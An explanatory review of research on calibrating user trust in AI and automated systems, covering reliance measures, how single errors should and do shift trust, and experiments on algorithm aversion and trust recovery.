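# Calibrating User Trust in AI Systems: Competence, Forgiveness of Errors and Over-Reliance

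## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust in a system matches the system's competence at each task. For example, a translation app may handle menus well but tenancy agreements badly. A traveller with well-calibrated trust would use it to order dinner but take a lease to someone who reads the language. The idea comes from research on industrial automation, where engineers wanted to help operators decide when to leave a process to the machine and when to step in. Researchers have since applied it to medical image classifiers, driver-assistance systems and chatbots built on large language models.

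All of these systems make mistakes, and how well users' trust matches a system's competence depends a good deal on how they react to those mistakes. Users who abandon a system after its first error lose its help with everything it does well, while those who ignore every error will eventually act on a bad answer. Forgiving errors can therefore move trust closer to the system's real competence or further from it, and working out which requires some definitions and a little arithmetic.

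### Trust, reliance and competence

Everyday speech uses "trust" both for a feeling and for an act. Researchers split the two. Trust is a user's belief that a system will help them in a situation where it could also let them down. Reliance is what the user does, such as following a recommendation or leaving the steering to the car. An observer can record reliance, but has to ask about trust. Competence belongs to the system: it is how often the system is right on a given kind of task. (Whether a system's own statements of confidence match how often it is right is a separate question, model confidence calibration, which concerns the system and not the user.)

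*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review, still supplies much of the field's vocabulary. It treats trust as part of a sequence in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances permit. Often they do not. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also act on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best choice available.

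An experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that attitude and behaviour are loosely related. Participants' questionnaire answers about relying on the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in what people did.

People can rely on automation too much, which Parasuraman and Riley called misuse in 1997, or neglect it, which they called disuse. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which become more common when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one day in a thousand, and the alarm sounds by mistake on one in a hundred days without a fault. With about ten false alarms for every real one, ignoring the alarm starts to seem sensible to the crew.

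The current terms are over-reliance, which means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting or not using it when it is right and would help. Lee and See illustrate over-reliance with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of under-reliance is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add a more recent case of over-reliance in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, where lawyers submitted a court brief containing six citations that a language model had invented.

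Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice, or to take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking for oneself. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecast over an algorithm's more accurate one, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

### What well-placed trust looks like

Lee and See describe well-placed trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. They define calibration as how closely trust matches a system's capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an assistant answers 95% of arithmetic questions and 45% of local history questions correctly, while a user expects 70% accuracy on both. The user's expectation is correct for an even mix of questions, but it is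 25 points too low for arithmetic and 25 points too high for local history. Resolution is poor here because a large difference in capability produces little difference in trust.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions or circumstances. With high functional specificity, a user has different expectations for each function or mode of the system. With high temporal specificity, the user's expectations change with circumstances, as when a driver expects less from lane-keeping in heavy rain. A questionnaire that yields one trust score per person can at best show whether trust is right on average.

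Research on trust between people suggests that it depends on the other party's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, meaning skill in the domain, adherence to principles that the trusting person accepts, and good intentions toward that person. Lee and See link these to performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) observe in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that ability applies reasonably well to software, but benevolence and integrity are harder to apply to something that is not an agent.

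People may still perceive such qualities, and this affects how they react to errors. Lee and See report, from research on personal relationships, that trust based on understanding the other party's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone. An assistant that seems well-meaning might therefore keep a user's trust through a run of mistakes. Trust repair (an apology, explanation, promise or denial meant to restore trust after an error) can influence the same perceptions, but an apology alone does not make the next answer more likely to be correct.

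### A hundred questions

Measuring reliance on advice requires knowing what the user would have done without it. Most recent studies therefore have the user answer, see the system's advice, and answer again. Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on this design.

- Relative AI reliance is the share of helpful advice that the user adopts. Among the cases where the user's first answer was wrong and the advice right, it is the proportion in which the user switched to the advice.
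- Relative self-reliance is the share of harmful advice that the user resists. Among the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, it is the proportion in which the user kept the first answer.

Both measures range from 0 to 1. They exclude cases in which the user's first answer matches the system's advice, because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the system or on their own judgment.

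In a worked example of these measures, a user and a system each answer 100 two-option questions, and the user then makes a final choice for each. When their answers match, the user keeps the shared answer.

| Who is right at first | Questions | User follows the system's differing advice | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 48 | – | 48 |
| Only the system | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| Only the user | 12 | 9 | 3 |
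| Neither | 8 | – | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 33 | 75 |

Always following the system would score 80, never following it would score 60, and picking the right side in every disagreement would score 92. The user in the table adopts 24 of 32 helpful suggestions, a relative AI reliance of 0.75, and resists 3 of 12 harmful ones, a relative self-reliance of 0.25. The final score of 75 is 15 points better than working alone. But this user follows the system in three quarters of the disagreements whether it is right or wrong, and following it at random at that rate would score the same on average. Anyone who follows a fixed share *f* of the differing advice, regardless of its quality, scores 60 + 20*f* on average, and their two measures add up to 1.

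Counting the agreements makes the same user look slightly discerning. The user ends up with the system's answer in 72 of the 80 cases where it is right (90%) and in 17 of the 20 where it is wrong (85%). The gap comes entirely from questions on which the user and the system agreed before any advice arrived.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates discernment from mere willingness by means of signal detection theory, a standard method for studying how well people tell signal from noise. Let *H* be the share of correct advice that a user follows, *F* the share of incorrect advice, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. Then

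$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right].$$

*d′* measures how well a user tells right advice from wrong, and *c* measures the user's overall tendency to accept or reject advice. A negative *c* means the user tends to accept it. For the disagreements in the table, where *H* and *F* are both 0.75, *d′* is 0 and *c* is about −0.67.

The usual definitions support both the view that this user relies on the system too little and the view that they rely on it too much. The user scores below the system alone, which suggests too little reliance, but they accepted wrong advice 9 times and rejected right advice 8 times, which suggests too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual definitions for this reason in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

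Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the level of reliance as the probability of following the system when it and the user disagree, and by measuring the loss from that level separately from the loss from poor selection. In the example there are 44 disagreements. A perfect selector would follow the system in 32 of them (73%) and score the maximum of 92. The user follows it in 33 (75%) and scores 17 points less. A perfect selector who had to follow the system 33 times would score 91, so only one of those 17 points is lost to the level of reliance. The other 16 are lost to accepting advice in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

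The same pattern appears in experimental data. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Participants relied on the AI more than they ideally should have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from poor discrimination. Telling such people to trust the system less would hardly help, because they need to see which answers are suspect.

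The same check applies to the experiment that Schemmer and colleagues ran to demonstrate their measures. Two hundred people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. The researchers picked the reviews so that the advice was right half the time. Without explanations, participants adopted 29.6% of the helpful advice and resisted 71.9% of the harmful advice. They therefore accepted 28.1% of the harmful advice, almost the same share as for helpful advice, so they mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, which seems too generous. A second group also saw the words that had most influenced the classifier. They adopted 38.9% of the helpful advice, an increase of borderline statistical significance, and resisted 69.5% of the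 harmful advice. These figures do suggest some ability to tell good advice from bad.

Whether anyone could reach 92 in the example depends on whether the system's errors are random or systematic, meaning that they follow a pattern a person can learn. If all the errors were random, and users had no idea where their own answers were strong, the best policy would be to follow the system every time and score 80. That is five points more than the user in the table scores by using judgement, even though it means accepting all 12 pieces of harmful advice.

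### How much one error should count

Forgiving an error can mean that a user keeps using the system, or that they keep relying on it as much as before. For example, a driver whose lane assistance lets the car drift toward the edge of the road might leave it switched on but now keep both hands on the wheel. This driver has forgiven the error only in the first sense. Researchers who record only continued use cannot distinguish this driver from one who goes back to reading messages while driving.

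How far should a single error lower a user's estimate of competence? Take a system with 18 successes and 2 failures on some kind of task. The simplest estimate is the proportion of successes, 18/20 = 0.90. One more failure makes it 18/21, or 0.857. Nine successes in a row restore it, since 27/30 is again 0.90. More generally, if the estimate stands at *p* after *n* tasks,

$$\text{drop after one failure} = \frac{p}{n+1}, \qquad \text{successes needed to restore } p = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

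How much one failure lowers the estimate depends on the length of the record. After 200 tasks with a success rate of 0.90, one failure lowers the estimate by less than half a percentage point. The number of successes needed to make up for the failure depends only on the estimate's level before it: four at 0.80, nine at 0.90 and ninety-nine at 0.99. People who use a very good system for years will barely lower their estimate after a mistake, but they will also, rightly, be slow to return to exactly the estimate they had.

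Some forgiveness is therefore correct. If a user who is right 60% of the time alone abandons a system because its estimated competence fell from 90% to 86%, they lose most of its benefit in response to a small revision. This calculation assumes that the tasks are alike and that users can easily bear the consequences of a wrong answer. If either assumption is false, forgiving the error can be a mistake. Laboratory experiments with automated aids also show that actual users may not weigh successes and failures equally.

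An error may reveal a whole class of errors. Suppose all three failures concerned time zones, and no other task did. The system then got 0 out of 3 right on time zones and 18 out of 18 on everything else, so its overall success rate of 0.857 is a poor estimate for both. The sensible reaction is to stop relying on it for time zones, at least until there is more evidence, and to rely on it slightly more than before for other tasks. If the user understands the cause, one error can be enough to identify the class. A chatbot with no access to anything written since last year will keep getting this year's new tax rates wrong, however good its record on other questions.

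The worse an error would be, the more competent a system must be before a user should rely on it without checking. Suppose an undetected error is *L* times as bad as having to check an answer, and a check always finds the error. Skipping the check is then worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*L* is less than 1, which means *p* must be above 1 − 1/*L*. For *L* = 4 the threshold is 0.75, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.857 doesn't change whether the user should check. For *L* = 8 it is 0.875, so the one failure is enough reason to start checking, and the user should continue until there have been four more successes. For *L* = 100 it is 0.99, and the user should have been checking all along. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of signal detection, treating over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one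 that is too strict.

### Disputes about measurement

Researchers have not agreed on how to score reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten counted over- and under-reliance across all cases, ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, and two measured whether the system's influence on the final decision was beneficial or detrimental. The choice of measure can change the result. For the eight questions in the example that both the user and the system got wrong, counting all cases gives eight instances of over-reliance, while the measures of Schemmer and colleagues record nothing. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise, and seven used a simulated AI system.

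Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that studies measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two concepts are distinct. Experimenters vary how good the system is and count how often users follow its advice. Reported and actual reliance correlate only modestly, so this count is a poor measure of trust as an attitude. It can show that people acted appropriately, but not what they believed.

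Measuring trust by asking people directly also has problems. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 British adults 15 AI assessments of skin lesions each. For every case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so participants barely distinguished between the three concepts. The researchers also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but participants had little to learn from because nobody told them the correct answer after each rating.

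Benk and Sokol accept trust calibration for well-defined problems but object to its use as a general standard, because it presupposes a known right answer, a stable point of reference, and a fixed set of goals and options. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is, correctly, the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about the path's length, but length was perhaps the wrong thing to ask about, and the hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience. They think the framework of Guo and colleagues has the same limitation, since it works only once someone has settled what counts as a good result.

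Reliance is hard to measure in open conversation with a chatbot. The usual measures require the user to accept or reject a definite recommendation, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this seldom happens in conversation. Users ask, rephrase, and take a sentence from one reply and a line of reasoning from another. A single reply may also have correct facts but faulty logic. It is unclear whether someone who accepts a chatbot's argument but not its recommendation has relied on it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the system's text remains in the user's final draft, tracking its influence from turn to turn, and recording whether users open the sources.

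They also propose judging reliance by outcomes in areas without a clear right answer. Over-reliance would then mean relying on the system and not achieving the desired result. This definition suits career advice better than an answer key does, but it depends partly on luck. The hiker followed correct advice and would still count as over-reliant because of a wet slope. Records of checking avoid this problem because they show what users did before the outcome was known, though a user can check diligently and still accept a wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues found few studies of reliance on language models, and most of those asked people to judge factual statements true or false, a task much closer to the hundred questions above than to an ordinary chat.

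## Automated aids in the laboratory: how trust falls after an error and how it returns

A user who judges a system fairly on its record should think only slightly less of it after one failure in a long run of successes. Psychologists study how people actually respond by giving them a machine that fails at chosen moments and asking, task after task, how much they trust it. John Lee, who later wrote the 2004 review with See, did early work of this kind with Neville Moray, using a simulated pasteurisation plant.

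### A plant with faulty pumps

Lee and Moray's participants ran a pasteurisation system with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. According to Yang, Schemanske and Searle's *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose gradually while the pumps worked and fell sharply after each fault.

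Lee and Moray described this course with a time-series model, in which trust after each trial depends on trust after the previous one, on the plant's output and on whether a fault occurred. A simplified version is

$$T_t = aT_{t-1} + bP_t - cF_t,$$

where *P* is the output on trial *t*, *F* is 1 if there was a fault and 0 if there was none, and *a* lies between 0 and 1. A fault lowers trust by *c* at once. One trial later, trust is still *ac* lower than it would have been, then *a*²*c*, and so on. If *a* were 0.7, about a quarter of the loss would remain after four more trials. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation covering four experiments with a plant of this kind, also found that the effects of a fault spread over several trials.

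In later work, Lee and Moray found that operators use automatic controllers when their trust in them exceeds their self-confidence, meaning their confidence in their own manual control, and switch to manual control when the reverse is true. If a fault lowers two operators' trust from 8 to 6, the one whose self-confidence is 7 will take over, while the one whose self-confidence is 5 will leave the controller on.

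In the dissertation, trust and self-confidence together accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. That is far more than the 18% in the language-model experiment described earlier, though Lee's model also included each operator's leaning towards automatic or manual control.

Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and Moray's (1992) *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* introduced disturbances that impaired the operators' own ability to control the plant. Very few operators switched to automatic control, even when manual control led to a catastrophic failure. When faults made automatic control impossible, however, operators did switch to manual, which was the correct response. Staying with manual control when their own ability was impaired was under-reliance, and better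 information about the controllers might not have corrected it, because these operators were overestimating themselves.

Distrust also had a useful effect, as Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. Close monitoring lets an operator catch a controller's next fault and also see it succeed. An operator who takes over and runs a pump by hand learns nothing new about its automatic controller, and so sees no successes that could restore trust.

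Two experiments may help explain why faults hurt trust in machines so much. *The dynamics of trust* compared automation with human partners in equivalent process-control tasks, and found that trust affected how people allocated tasks in both cases, but less strongly with human partners. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated a 1996 pasteurisation experiment by Muir and Moray, who had concluded that operators' trust rests first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. In the repeat, dependability predicted overall trust best. If trust in a machine rests mainly on its dependability, a fault undermines that trust directly, while trust in a human partner can also rest on the partner's good intentions.

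### Expecting a near-perfect machine

The plant operators built up trust over days, but in many other settings people trust an aid before they have seen it do anything. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which students judged, with help from an automated aid, whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

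Researchers call the expectation behind this reaction the perfect automation schema. People who hold it think a machine is either working and hardly ever wrong, or broken. They do not expect it to have good and bad days as a colleague does, so they see an error as an alarming sign that it is broken.

How far trust falls after one error depends heavily on what the user expected of the aid. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that an aid is sound and errs once in 100 tasks, and a 20% chance that it is defective and errs 40 times in 100. The user expects it to be right about 91% of the time. After one error, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) raises the chance that the aid is defective from 20% to 91%, and expected accuracy falls to 64%. In the earlier example of a 20-task record, one failure lowered the estimate only from 90% to about 86%.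 The larger fall follows correctly from the user's assumption that an aid is either near-perfect or very poor, but that assumption is wrong because most aids lie in between.

The same user would need just eight successes in a row to return to the original estimate. But they would have to keep watching the aid, and a user who is right 70% of the time alone has little reason to keep consulting an aid that seems to be right 64% of the time. This may be why a first error can have lasting effects, including algorithm aversion, even on people who would readily change their minds.

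An explanation of why the aid might err removes the surprise of an error, because the error no longer implies that the machine is broken. In the experiments of Dzindolet and colleagues, such an explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when the extra trust was unwarranted. One would expect this if the explanation works by making errors seem normal. A good aid and a poor one can err for the same reason, so a user who knows the reason still doesn't know how often errors occur. To improve calibration, an explanation has to help the user recognize the cases where the aid is likely to be wrong.

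### Easy errors, false alarms and misses

Users also judge an aid by which tasks it gets wrong. In two target-detection experiments, some participants had an aid that erred only on difficult images, while others had one that also erred when the target was easy to see. Errors on easy images made participants trust the aid less and disagree with it more on the difficult images, where they most needed its help, and their overall performance suffered.

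One reason is that people notice easy errors. A user who can see the target knows at once that the aid has missed it, but on a difficult image the user may be unable to tell whether the aid is right. Another is that people assume an aid that fails at an easy task will also fail at a hard one. This assumption is usually right about people, since a student who cannot add fractions is unlikely to solve differential equations. But tasks that are easy or hard for people are not necessarily so for machines. Unusual lighting can cause an image classifier to miss a soldier standing in the open, even if it detects camouflage better than any human observer. A user who rejects its advice on camouflage because of that miss is wrongly generalising from the easy task.

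The experiment by Yang and colleagues gives this explanation some support. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then presented pairs of images and asked which of the two they had seen. Participants chose, received an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. When wrong advice led to a wrong final answer, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant's first choice had been right and by 4.2 if it had been wrong, but this difference was only marginally significant. The evidence was stronger for correct advice. When it was followed by a correct final answer, trust rose by 1.9 points if the first choice had been wrong and by 1.2 if it had been right.

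People also forgave the aid more when their final answer was right. Among participants who started with the right answer and then received wrong advice, those who followed it and ended up wrong lowered their trust by 5.0 points, while those who ignored it and ended up right lowered theirs by 3.7. The aid had made the same error in both cases. This leniency is a calibration mistake, because the next user may not spot the error in time.

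A false alarm and a miss call for different changes in behaviour. A false alarm reports a danger that isn't there, and a miss leaves a real one unreported. Two monitoring aids could each judge 100 situations, 20 of them dangerous, and each be right 90 times.

| | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in total | 30 | 10 |
| Alarms that are real | 20 | 10 |
| Silences in total | 70 | 90 |
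| Silences that hide a danger | 0 | 10 |

Users of the first of these aids should check its alarms but can relax while it is silent. Users of the second should act on every alarm and keep looking for danger between alarms. A user told only that an aid is 90% accurate wouldn't know which to do.

Laboratory participants only partly make these adjustments. In experiments that combined a tracking task with monitoring a system for faults, people using an aid prone to misses checked the raw data more while the aid was silent, as they should. People using an aid prone to false alarms were understandably slower to respond to alarms, but they were also less willing to depend on the aid's silence, even though its silence was reliable. False alarms therefore did more damage overall than misses. The experiments on easy errors found similar effects for both kinds of error, so the difference probably depends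 on the task. It should matter most when each false alarm interrupts other work.

### Trust as a running count

In the picture experiment, correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. In comparisons where only the advice differed, an error lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found a similar imbalance in a simulated control room, where a diagnostic aid's failures affected both trust and how uncritically people followed the aid more than its correct recommendations did.

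The figures do not establish that people weigh failures three times as heavily as successes. Even if a user counts every task equally, a failure lowers their estimate *p* of the aid's reliability by *p*/(1 − *p*) times as much as a success raises it, which is three times as much at *p* = 0.75. The final trust ratings that Yang and colleagues collected averaged about 71 across the groups, which would give a ratio of about 2.4 without any bias. The steep falls in trust in Lee and Moray's plant call for the same caution, because a fault in a machine that nearly always works is more informative than another success.

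Detecting a real bias requires a model that separates the weights from the level of trust. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built one by treating trust as two running totals, α for successes and β for failures. Each success adds *w*ₛ to α and each failure adds *w*_f to β. Predicted trust is then

$$T = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

The model represents trust as the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. When successes and failures have equal weight, the model behaves like the simple success rate. When failures weigh more, a single error lowers trust further and trust takes longer to return.

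In the earlier record of 18 successes and 2 failures, trust is 0.90. If the user now counts each new failure as 5 and each success as 1, one error raises β from 2 to 7 and lowers trust to 18/25, or 0.72. The user must then see 45 successes in a row to restore trust to 0.90 (63/70), compared with nine if failures and successes had equal weight.

If the aid really is right 90% of the time, the user will almost never see that recovery. The chance of 45 successes in a row is 0.9⁴⁵, less than 1%, compared with 39% for a run of nine. New failures keep arriving, each counted five times. Guo and Yang show that for an aid with constant reliability *r*, trust settles at

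$$\frac{r w_s}{r w_s + (1-r)w_f}.$$

For *r* = 0.90 and a weight of 5, this is 0.64. More experience brings the user closer to 0.64, so here it makes calibration worse. If users compare this figure with their own ability, as Lee and Moray's operators seemed to, someone who is right 70% of the time alone will end up not using an aid that is right 90% of the time.

Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. An automated detector, correct 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, alerted them to possible threats, and they rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the researchers estimated typical starting values and weights from the other 38 people, then adjusted them with that person's first ten ratings and one further rating every ten trials. For most participants, failures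 did weigh more than successes. The model's typical prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a time-series model of Lee and Moray's type and 0.139 for a model called Optimo. Optimo was at a disadvantage because it normally also uses people's interventions, and the researchers had restricted all three models to the machine's performance record and the trust ratings.

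The model was more accurate when it received those ratings more often. Its error fell to 0.059 with a new rating every two trials and rose to 0.085 with one every 25. It also fit some people better than others. Guo and Yang sorted participants into Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. Bayesian decision makers' trust followed the drones' performance and gradually settled, as the model predicts. Oscillators' ratings swung widely throughout. Disbelievers reported low trust however well the drones performed, so a run of good performance that would restore a Bayesian decision maker's trust does little to raise theirs.

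The weight of 5 in the example is probably higher than most people's. In the picture experiment, final trust averaged 56.6 with the aid that was right 70% of the time, 73.8 at 80% and 81.6 at 90%. If these ratings had settled and meant the same as expected accuracy, the weight of a failure in the formula would be between about 1.4 and 2. Both assumptions are doubtful, because there were only 40 trials and the scale ran from no trust to complete trust. Still, average trust rose with reliability and was somewhat lower than it, which suggests a moderate bias against the aid.

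The earlier experiments cast doubt on the simplifications in Guo and Yang's model. It gives all successes the same weight and all failures the same weight, so a miss on an easy image counts as much as a false alarm on a difficult one. It also assumes that the machine never improves and that the user immediately learns whether it was right. People also often learn about a system's failures from others. *TIP* (2023), a trust model for teams of several people and robots, accounts for this with an approach inspired by the reputation systems of online shops, where buyers can learn about sellers they have never dealt with.

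### One mistake in fourteen images

Because the model only adds up totals, the order of successes and failures also has no effect on its result. It predicts the same final trust after thirteen successes and one failure whether the failure came first or last. Lee and Moray's time-series model predicts higher final trust when the failure came first, since the effect of an early fault has had time to fade. A recent experiment with an AI image classifier allows a comparison of the two predictions.

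Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine they were either military operators looking for threats or moderators protecting teenagers on social media. Each saw the classifier's verdict on 14 images, said whether they agreed, and then learned the correct answer. For most participants, the classifier made one error, a false alarm about something harmless, on the first image, the last image or a random one. A separate group had already judged which false alarms were severe and which were minor. Control groups saw no error. Participants then rated their trust on 12 items scored from 1 to 5.

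| Average trust | Error first | Error at random | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-error groups | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor-error groups | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Minor errors left trust at the control group's level, whenever they occurred. Severe errors lowered trust, most of all when they occurred on the last image. One participant remarked that the classifier "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Average trust differed by 0.14 between the two control groups although neither saw an error, which gives a rough idea of how much averages can vary by chance. When the researchers excluded the control groups, severity and timing each still had a significant effect, but the evidence that a late error is especially harmful when severe became weaker (*p* = 0.08).

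In the military setting, a severe error on the last image left trust 0.85 points below that of the control group. In the social-media setting, the gap was 0.55 points and not statistically significant. Freel and colleagues conclude that low stakes can protect trust even from a severe late error. Their overall analysis doesn't support this, because it found no significant difference between the settings in how severity and timing affected trust. The written comments are consistent with their conclusion, however. Moderators who saw a severe error at the start often grew more positive about the classifier as it labeled the remaining images correctly, while military operators tended to stay wary.

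The severity effect agrees with the picture experiment, where people forgave bad advice more readily if it had done no harm. Higher stakes also justify some extra caution. Three of the 12 trust items asked about risk, caution and negative consequences, so participants could lower their scores on these without thinking the classifier less accurate. The timing effect fits Lee and Moray's fading faults better than the running count. However, Freel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a companion robot in which severe errors at the beginning did more harm than those at the end.

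The finding that minor errors did not harm trust is harder to reconcile with the perfect automation schema, which implies that any error should come as a shock. This may be because the instructions warned participants that the AI device "may not be perfect". In the soldier-detection studies, too, people tolerated errors better when they had a reason to expect them. Freel and colleagues' participants rated their trust immediately after the last image, so it is unclear how long the loss of trust from a late error would have lasted. The researchers warn that a designer could exploit the timing effect by putting a system's accurate outputs last, which would raise users' trust without improving the system's accuracy, but they did not test such a design.

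## The forecasting model people abandoned after seeing it err

People give a machine much lower trust ratings after it makes errors, but they have no money at stake when they rate it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which 2,367 participants each chose whether to tie a bonus to the forecasts of a statistical model or a human. The model forecast better in all five, yet participants who had seen its forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not.

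### A choice between two forecasters

In the first experiment, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read a real past applicant's details, such as test scores, work experience and essay quality, and predicted the applicant's percentile rank for success among classmates. The ranking combined grades, classmates' respect and early career progress. A statistical model built from hundreds of earlier students' records made the same predictions from the same details.

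The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned after each one how far off they and the model were. A second group saw only their own results, and a third saw only the model's. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, and the choice applied to all ten. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned them $1.

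Two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 participants, used American states instead of applicants. Participants ranked the states from 1 to 50 by their number of departing airline passengers. A perfect forecast earned $1, and each rank of error cost 15 cents. In another experiment, the alternative to the model was a stranger who had taken part in the first experiment. The remaining experiment showed all 206 participants both sets of results and varied the payment rule. Changing the rule affected the strength of the aversion but did not remove it.

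Neither the model nor the participants forecast the applicants well. In the paid round of the first experiment, the model missed by 22.1 percentiles on average and participants by 26.6. Someone who answered "50" for every applicant would miss by about 25 if the applicants' percentiles were evenly spread. The airline task was easier, and the model's lead was larger. In the bigger of the two experiments, the model missed by 4.3 ranks on average and participants by 8.3.

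People who had not seen the model's results tended to choose it, or split about evenly. Those who had seen both the model's results and the human forecaster's chose the model less often. The test statistics that Dietvorst and colleagues report imply a gap between these groups of about 40 percentage points in the first experiment, 15 in the larger airline experiment and 23 in the experiment where the human forecaster was a stranger. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results had seen the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its results, although this difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline experiment.

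People were assigned to groups at random, so the groups differed only in what they had seen. Seeing a person's misses did not significantly reduce the share who bet on the person, as it should have if practice had only taught people that the task was hard. The experiments cannot separate the effect of seeing the model err from the effect of seeing it perform at all, because any model of such uncertain outcomes will err.

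### Better beliefs, worse bets

Participants also estimated how accurate each forecaster was. Their estimates can be compared with the actual results for the first experiment and the larger airline experiment.

| | Estimate, seen neither | Estimate, seen both | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants: model within 5 percentiles | 47% | 37% | 18% |
| Applicants: participant within 5 percentiles | 37% | 32% | 14% |
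| Airlines: model's average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Airlines: participant's average error, in ranks | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Airlines: states the model ranks exactly, of 50 | 30 | 16 | 6 |
| Airlines: states the participant ranks exactly, of 50 | 17 | 9 | 2 |

People began with unrealistically high expectations of the model, much as the perfect automation schema would predict. After seeing its results, they estimated more accurately how often its forecasts were exactly or nearly right, so by that measure their trust became better calibrated. But they came to overestimate its average error. On every measure, people who had seen both forecasters still expected the model, on average, to do better than they would. They gave these estimates after placing their bets, so anyone who had bet on themselves had a reason to understate the model's performance.

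The confidence ratings help explain why so many people chose against the model. In the first experiment, people who had seen neither forecaster perform rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.7. Among those who had seen both, the ratings were 2.6 and 2.7. Lee and Moray's plant operators used automatic control when they trusted it more than themselves. The participants here seem to have followed a similar rule, and most of those who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. A drop of less than half a point in confidence in the model was therefore enough to change many decisions.

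When a person and a model seem equally good, people may choose the person partly because they believe people improve. Participants rated humans above the model at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) tested this explanation in seven studies and found that consumers avoid algorithms that err because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes. In *Preventing algorithm aversion*, which reports five experiments with 1,167 people, participants used algorithms more in financial and health tasks when a label described the algorithms as learning.

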